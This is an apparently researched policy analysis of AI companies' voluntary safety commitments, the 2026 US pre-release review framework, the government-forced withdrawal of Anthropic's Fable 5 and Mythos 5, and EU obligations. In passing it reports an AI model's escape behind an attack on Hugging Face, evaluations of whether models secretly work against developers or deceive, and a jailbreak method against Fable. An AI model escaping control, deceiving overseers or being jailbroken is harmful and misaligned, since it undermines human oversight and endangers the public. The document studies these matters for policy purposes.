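The institute's index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts graded the companies on the US letter scale, from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points). Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+ (2.66 points). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies scored lowest on "existential safety", which covers their plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI each got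 a D+ there, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got an F.

These grades measure how good a company's safety practices are, and only partly whether it keeps its commitments. A company could keep every promise and still fail because it had promised too little. The reviewers could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked, and only five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute admits it cannot check companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

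The institute isn't neutral about voluntary commitments. Its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, said in June 2026 that voluntary frameworks "are not enough" and that the government needs the power to block dangerous systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. But the rankings don't depend much on who does the scoring, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also took the top three places in the university researchers' study, with Meta some way behind.

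### Late reports and partial access

In 2023 the companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety testing of significant new models. In 2025 some of these reports came out after the models did. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a short safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the first version was experimental. xAI took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

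The wording of the 2023 promise made these excuses possible. As Wang and colleagues point out, the July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, and the September version only to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company could release a model to millions of people and argue that neither version covered it. Publishing a report even a few weeks late also matters, because people use a new model most eagerly just after its release, when outsiders without a report know least about its dangers.

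Access for government testers has been uneven too. In 2023 leading developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024, but that it was unclear whether OpenAI had given the institute any model before release. The obstacles may have been partly practical. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called testing before release "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

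Outside testing can also come too late to protect a company's own staff and systems. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its flagship model only after it had been widely used inside the company. This didn't break the usual promise, which is to test before public release.

### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in 2023, contained the industry's best-known promise of restraint. The company said it would pause training if its safety measures did not keep up with its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now says it would consider a delay if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

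Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic, which faces the same prisoner's dilemma as the two firms, argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

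Critics reply that Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise. One of the index's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute recommends that the company reverse it. The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets it adjust its requirements depending on how competitors behave. If every company may relax its safeguards when another does, one careless developer can free the rest to do the same.

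Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would achieve little. But that is a reason not to rely on unilateral promises to stop, because the company would be free to break one in the situation it was written for. To its credit, Anthropic announced the change instead of quietly ignoring the old rule. Customers and officials who relied on the 2023 version still had no way to hold the company to it.

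In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute describes the conditions as very demanding, because well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. The proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting alternative.

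When Anthropic removed the old promise, which might have stopped it, it also began to publish regular risk reports and have outsiders review some of them, which let them see more of its reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that for one report from February 2026, the evaluator could examine five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

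### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

The clearest case of a developer holding back a model at some disadvantage to itself is Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which caused alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The model could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic still had not released Mythos to the public in early June, and Fable 5, a related model it released that month, had additional safeguards.

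No law required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, as supporters of self-policing can fairly point out. The company's safety framework didn't require it either, according to Anthropic's technical report on the model. The restriction also came less than two months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so the case is better evidence of the company's judgement than of the effect of its promises. A different management, or the same one under more financial pressure, could have chosen not to restrict the model without breaking a promise.

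OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra can be read in a similar way. Both companies also had the commercial reasons for caution that Sacks describes.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a better example of a promise affecting a release. The company could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Its framework required stronger safeguards in that case, so Anthropic added them for the release, including filters against dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. The promise changed how Anthropic released Opus 4 but didn't stop the release. That may be the most such promises can usually do, because adding a filter costs a developer much less than giving up a product.

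### What the signatories of the accord have done

The White House accord of September 2026 came without deadlines. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies that had signed it, and the White House announced the first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company should have done | By |
|---|---|
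| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engaged an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Published a plan and timetable for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopted minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Brought independent directors together to check that it is keeping the accord (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

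These dates make the accord easier to check. If a company has no outside auditor on New Year's Day, everyone can see that it missed the deadline. But the companies don't have to set minimum standards until a month after they hire their auditors, and they write the standards themselves. The accord also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the board committee could meet on schedule with no audit to read. The promise to hold that meeting is weaker than the others, because the White House wrote only that the companies "will aim to" hold it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

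Anthropic and OpenAI had already brought in outsiders. Their programmes also test whether they keep a stronger promise, made earlier in September, to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that the accord seemed to add little to what leading companies had already promised.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give a METR team employee-level access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk evaluators use. Employees can speak to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models.

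METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, but METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, so it can warn readers if something important is missing. But evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need permission to publish.

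Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts the comparison, saying in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, and says METR's staff will have to spend much of their time keeping up with the documents. He would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

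OpenAI's programme followed a month later, with four organisations named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings. Transluce will review the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes this work as a six-week pilot at OpenAI's offices.

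The assessors can see valuable material, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that each has a very narrow task and that only two seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so an employee worried about management is unlikely to approach them.

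OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord but falls short of the promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September. That seems right, since OpenAI delivered something useful within about two months, but less than Altman had offered when public anger over the Hugging Face attack was at its height.

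### Lessons from chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried self-policing for much longer. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies created a programme called Responsible Care. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. At first, the association did not require outside checks on whether members followed the codes, and it did not expel those that fell short.

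Economists and management scholars later studied the programme and found mixed results. Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, that members had reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in 2013 that members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than they would have outside the programme. But in a separate study, they found that membership made accidents much less likely.

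One plausible explanation is that a company pays for much of the damage and lost production from an accident, while its pollution mostly harms other people. If so, AI companies' promises should work best against failures that embarrass them or anger their customers, and worst against dangers to people who have no dealings with them. The comparison is imperfect because environmental law also applied to chemical companies throughout, and because researchers could measure their emissions from reports that American law required, whereas nobody has comparable figures for the risks from AI models.

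The American nuclear industry designed a stronger system. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect and rate every plant. It shows chief executives how their plants compare with others, and poor ratings can raise a company's insurance costs. The institute doesn't publish the ratings, so the pressure comes mostly from within the industry.

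Reactors became more reliable and had fewer emergency shutdowns in the following decades, and many people give the institute part of the credit. But when executives ignored the institute's criticism, a government regulator could still force them to act. By 1987 the institute had complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting enough change. That year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission discovered that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down.

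The accord adopts this model's inspections but not its shared ratings, its insurance costs or its regulator with the power to close a plant. The signatories could add the ratings, since they have already agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. Reactor operators also watched each other closely because they feared that one company's accident would ruin the rest. That fear would be harder to reproduce among AI companies, since one may expect to gain customers from a rival's disaster.

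### Whether a law would have done better

Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that most AI rules were too new for anyone to compare voluntary and mandatory ones properly. That is still largely true, although California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and America approached. The timing suggests that the law made them write more down, though the frameworks may also have grown for other reasons, such as the models' greater abilities. The frameworks still often lack measurable thresholds and truly independent audits.

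Law has the clearest advantage over voluntary commitments when a duty has a deadline. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its report on a new frontier model by the day it releases the model. A covered company that repeated Google's three-week delay could face a fine, and could not excuse the delay by calling a public release experimental. Mistral and Z.ai faced no penalty for missing the Seoul deadline for a framework, but a company covered by SB 53 would break the law every day it went without one.

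Promises that depend on judgement are harder to enforce by law. SB 53 was already in effect when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, but the law allowed the change because it lets developers rewrite their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and explain why. The prospect of fines could encourage such rewriting, but it cannot explain all of it, because in April 2025, before California passed the law, OpenAI had already made its own requirements depend on what competitors do. A statute could have held Anthropic to its old promise only by ordering the pause itself and defining the danger that triggers it, and no American law does either.

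## The American attempt at voluntary review in 2026

In 2026 the US government asked developers to let it examine their strongest models before release, though no law required them to agree. Ten days after President Trump made the request official, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited a launch at officials' request. These events are the best evidence so far on whether a voluntary review system remains voluntary in practice.

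### Testing by agreement

CAISI was already testing unreleased models with their developers' consent. It had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

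Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This let testers measure what a model would do for someone who got past its safeguards, but not how hard it was to get past them. That difficulty became the disputed point in June. Experts from other agencies could take part, and some of the work could be done in classified facilities. The announced terms gave CAISI no power to delay a release. CAISI expected its findings to lead to "voluntary product improvements".

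Some officials wanted more after Anthropic revealed in April what its Mythos model could do. They favoured a system that would give the government first access to new models but no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). By early May the White House had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its plans.

### The draft of May and the order of June

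Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called it off, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, reportedly helped persuade Trump to wait. Sacks dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

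Reports differ on whether the 90-day review was mandatory. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions an early, unsigned draft that would have made vetting compulsory. But CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* describes the framework in the shelved draft as already largely voluntary. BGR found only two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order: the shorter period and a consulting role for the Commerce Secretary. The most likely explanation is that officials considered a compulsory review in the spring and dropped it before 21 May.

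If so, the haggling over the number of days is odd, because a company that felt free to ignore the review would have had little reason to care whether it lasted 14 days or 90. The industry apparently expected to comply. Sacks called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. He also said the order was meant for models with a large jump in cyber capabilities, such as Mythos, not for every new version.

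Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3, which deals with review, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark measures only how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would therefore not qualify. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

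Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered one. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

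The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release, as news reports often say. If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on 1 September, the government's access would start no earlier than 2 August. The order sets no interval between the partner and public releases, so the public might get the model in October or never. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government a single day of access would still meet the order's terms.

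The order sets no standard that a model must pass and does not say what happens if officials and the developer disagree. If the 30 days run out before officials finish testing, or if the tests reveal a danger, the developer can apparently release the model anyway. The Brennan Center points out that developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they do.

Section 3 ends with a promise that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration often repeated this promise, but it limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves any authority that departments already have by law, including the Commerce Department's control over exports. It also gives companies no right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue to hold the government to 30 days. Just Security, a legal affairs site,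 adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, so Trump probably gave up no power by making the promise.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department used one of those powers on 12 June, seven weeks before the framework was due. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

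The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, later sued for the government's records, and its *Complaint* (2026) says the letter set a ninety-minute deadline. The *Complaint* also says nobody had ever used this export authority to control access to an AI model, though that does not settle whether the law allows it.

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The letter gave no details, but Anthropic learned that the method was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them without a jailbreak. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary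 Scott Bessent. Outsiders cannot tell which side was right, because Anthropic had a strong interest in making the flaw sound trivial and the government has not published its evidence.

Anthropic had already taken part in voluntary review. In the weeks before Fable's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped the company attack the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* recounts that, according to an official who spoke to Axios, the administration then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic then received an order.

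The same official said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Access to Mythos 5 returned first, for organisations that agencies had designated as trusted partners. The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and the shutdown ended on 1 July after 19 days, roughly when the official had predicted.

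### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on 25 June, and OpenAI launched a limited preview the following day.

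About 20 organisations got access, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Sam Altman told employees that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. In public he called the limited launch "bad news". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step and the quickest way to a full release, but argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

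Officials who worried about Fable had good reason to worry about GPT-5.6 too. OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while using about a third as many output tokens. Sol also found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, though it did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI judged Sol to be below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety framework.

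On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. About a week later, a White House official told CNBC the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. CNBC's report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also cited two people who said the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen those organisations themselves.

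| | Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government used | A voluntary framework | An export-control order | A request |
| When it acted | Before trusted partners get the model | After Fable's public release | Before public release |
| Who picked the early users | The developer and officials together | Agencies, when Mythos 5 returned | OpenAI, with officials' approval |
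| Longest time allowed | 30 days | No public limit | No public limit |
| Time taken | | 19 days | 12 days |

Neither episode followed the order's procedure, which did not yet exist. Many people had wondered whether the administration was singling out Anthropic, with which it was already in conflict. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concluded from the GPT-5.6 request that the administration was not singling out Anthropic, since OpenAI had no such conflict with it. Anthropic may have received an order, and OpenAI only a request, because Anthropic reportedly refused to wait while OpenAI agreed to.

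### The unpublished framework

The order also called for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE, without naming the participating companies or disclosing the terms. Protect Democracy argues that the clearinghouse depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share such information. That protection had lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and was due to expire again on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. A senior official admitted that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

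The review framework was ready on time at the start of August, but the White House would not publish it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports an official saying that the administration would not "broadcast" documents merely because they were unclassified. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the finished text with a larger group of companies, and those not invited had to rely on leaks.

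Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Several officials share the reviewing. Companies were reportedly told they should submit models that were nearly ready for release.

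These leaks suggest that the review now covers national security risk, which is broader than the cyber capabilities in section 3 of the order, so the government may be testing models for other dangers too. They also suggest that, in another change from the order, the government is asking for nearly finished models. This makes the tests more realistic, but too late to prevent problems during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks before the meeting.

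The framework also leaves out open-weight models and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This exempts the models for which a check before release matters most. If an open-weight model matched Mythos, its developer would not receive even a voluntary request under the framework. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, for the Daily Signal, that officials were considering adding open-weight models later. Staff from Nvidia, a leading American developer of such models, took part in the August meetings.

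Supporters of strict regulation and supporters of light regulation both criticised the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. Semafor reported concern in the industry that the secrecy might also keep out companies that had not been briefed, because they didn't know what they would be joining.

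Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, had written to the administration on 3 August. They asked it to explain within 30 days, in unclassified form, how it decides to limit access to a model. They called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable", warned that it could push customers towards Chinese models, and argued that a rigorous and predictable process needs a statute, according to MeriTalk. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, later wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

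The only public account of a completed review comes from OpenAI. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in early September Altman said the company had submitted its new Astra model and found the process "productive". He expected close work with government testers in America, Britain and elsewhere to become more important as models improved. This was more favourable than OpenAI's view in June, and it suggests that a large developer can tolerate the reviews. But a company has little reason to criticise officials in public when its next release depends on their goodwill.

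Neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra later in September over safety concerns, neither the company nor the government had to say whether government reviewers had influenced the decision.

### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes. It did not ask for the classified benchmark. The group sued on 1 September. In its summary of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that frontier models should face rigorous tests but that the public cannot simply trust this administration to run them fairly.

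The parties reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It did have to supply an index of them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

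| Record | Length | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July |
| A draft of the executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September |

The 28 messages are the most informative entry. The earliest dates from the day before OpenAI's limited preview and five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing partners before they had written the rules for doing so. The latest came more than two months after GPT-5.6's clearance, so government approval of early users continued after the June emergency. The government says it withheld the messages because the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. If the developers submitted those lists,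 they proposed the partners and officials approved them, which fits the order's promise of a joint choice.

The record the government cites for its legal authority is the draft of 24 May, dated three days after Trump called off the signing. The index lists no separate legal opinion, so Protect Democracy still doesn't know which law, if any, the government thinks supports the reviews.

The government argues that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". It relies partly on an exemption that protects only properly classified information, although the White House official had described the framework as unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it since. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the government's reasons.

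### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government before telling the public. They did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December, but said they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

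Section 3 of the executive order covers models that a developer plans to release. The NSA's reported request went further than the order's text because it concerned research inside the companies. It may also be a better example of a voluntary request than the GPT-5.6 episode if the companies have given the government only part of what it wanted, by continuing the research under their own restrictions, and are not punished for withholding the rest. But they may have agreed privately to more than they announced.

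### De facto licensing, an emergency or a missing law

Critics from several political camps describe the outcome as de facto licensing, in which developers need permission in practice although no rule requires it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in June that the order had really created an involuntary approval system, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to be approved. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, conceded that no single step had created such a system but argued that the steps together had. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result could be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

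This view explains OpenAI's behaviour well. The company wanted an open launch and disliked the restriction, but accepted it two weeks after watching Anthropic lose two models. A developer in that position doesn't need to be certain of punishment to agree. Suppose each day of a limited preview does it 1 unit of harm, and each day of a shutdown does 2 because existing customers lose a service they rely on. Twelve days of preview would do 12 units of harm, and nineteen days of shutdown would do 38. The developer does better by agreeing if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above about 32 per cent, and after 12 June that threshold may not have seemed high.

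But the comparison with licensing is inexact. Under a licensing law, Anthropic would have needed permission to release Fable 5. Instead, it released the model, reportedly against officials' wishes, and the government had to use an unrelated power to undo the release. Critics also have only one forced withdrawal to cite. A developer that expects officials to ignore its model, or that releases open weights, has no reason to wait for them. The evidence fits the narrower claim that a developer with a model as good at hacking as Mythos takes a serious risk if it refuses an official request.

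Defenders of the government can argue that June was an emergency. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, the official testing process was weeks from completion, and officials thought they had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They acted against particular models and lifted both restrictions within three weeks. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

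The emergency explanation does not fit the details of the order well. If Anthropic described the jailbreak correctly, GPT-5.5 could do the same work, yet the government took no public action against that model. The order also restricted people by nationality, although an American criminal could misuse a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Officials may have chosen that form because export law was the fastest tool they had. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had overreacted to a predictable problem because it had not hired the experts or prepared, PYMNTS reports. He called the outcome an "almost vibes-based system". An emergency also cannot explain the messages about trusted partners that continued into September.

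Others take the episode as proof that Congress must write a law. Anthropic made this argument on the night it lost its models. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Brennan Center adds that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to do the testing. A statute could specify in advance what triggers a restriction, how long it lasts and how a company can appeal. Anthropic had none of this on 12 June, and Executive Order 14409 would not have supplied it even if the framework had been ready.

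This seems the best supported of the three views, because it holds whether or not the government was right about Fable. If the danger was real, officials had to improvise with export rules and the company's goodwill, and if it was not, Anthropic had no quick way to prove it. But a new law would fix little if it left the old powers untouched, as section 5 of the order did, because officials who disliked the new procedure could go back to export controls. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by barring federal officials from using any other procedure to restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still get around that clause by citing foreign access to a model as the reason for an order.

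### What outsiders cannot check

The clearest sign that review was voluntary would be a developer that declined it, released its model and suffered no penalty. The public has no way to find out whether this has happened since August, whether every eligible developer takes part, or whether those that do are willing or afraid to refuse. The dispute over de facto licensing therefore rests mostly on two episodes from before the framework existed.

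*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists other basic facts that were still unknown in October, including which models the framework covers, who has a copy, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain, whose testers helped examine Fable before its launch. Protect Democracy notes that independent evaluators also can't tell whether the government tests for the kind of escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so they may be repeating its tests or leaving that risk untested.

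The secrecy around trusted partners also matters for fairness. A bank or software company with early access to a strong hacking model can repair its systems before attackers get the same tool, while its competitors don't know they are exposed. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly clears its own party's national committee for early access before an election, but not the other party's. Nobody has reported such a case, but outsiders couldn't rule one out while the lists are secret.

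Much of this could be public without helping an attacker. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that review before release is reasonable and compares it with older export rules. For decades, the government has published the thresholds in those rules, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly publish the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review and keep the test questions secret. They could also publish how many models they have reviewed, how long each review took, and how many developers refused.

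## Review and regulation in the European Union, Britain and China

Other governments had systems for overseeing AI models before the American framework of 2026. The European Union imposes legal duties on developers and can penalise them later. Britain tests models that developers choose to share. China requires companies to register chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public. Of the three, only China makes companies wait for clearance, and most of its checks have little to do with the dangers that worry American supporters of review.

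### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and another for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

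Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be subject to the European duties but not to those in the American state laws. A developer can argue that its model's characteristics make it an exception. The Commission, the EU's executive, can amend the criteria as technology changes, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it. The EU can therefore adjust to more efficient training, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let American officials raise their threshold but not lower it.

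The developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, test the model with state-of-the-art methods and try to make it misbehave. Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, also requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. The developer must report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. The risks listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation.

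None of these duties requires a developer to get approval before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold, so officials may hear about the model before training ends. But they do not have to reply, and the developer can release the model without waiting for a response. The Act is light-touch regulation, though it also includes a power to recall models.

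### The Code of Practice

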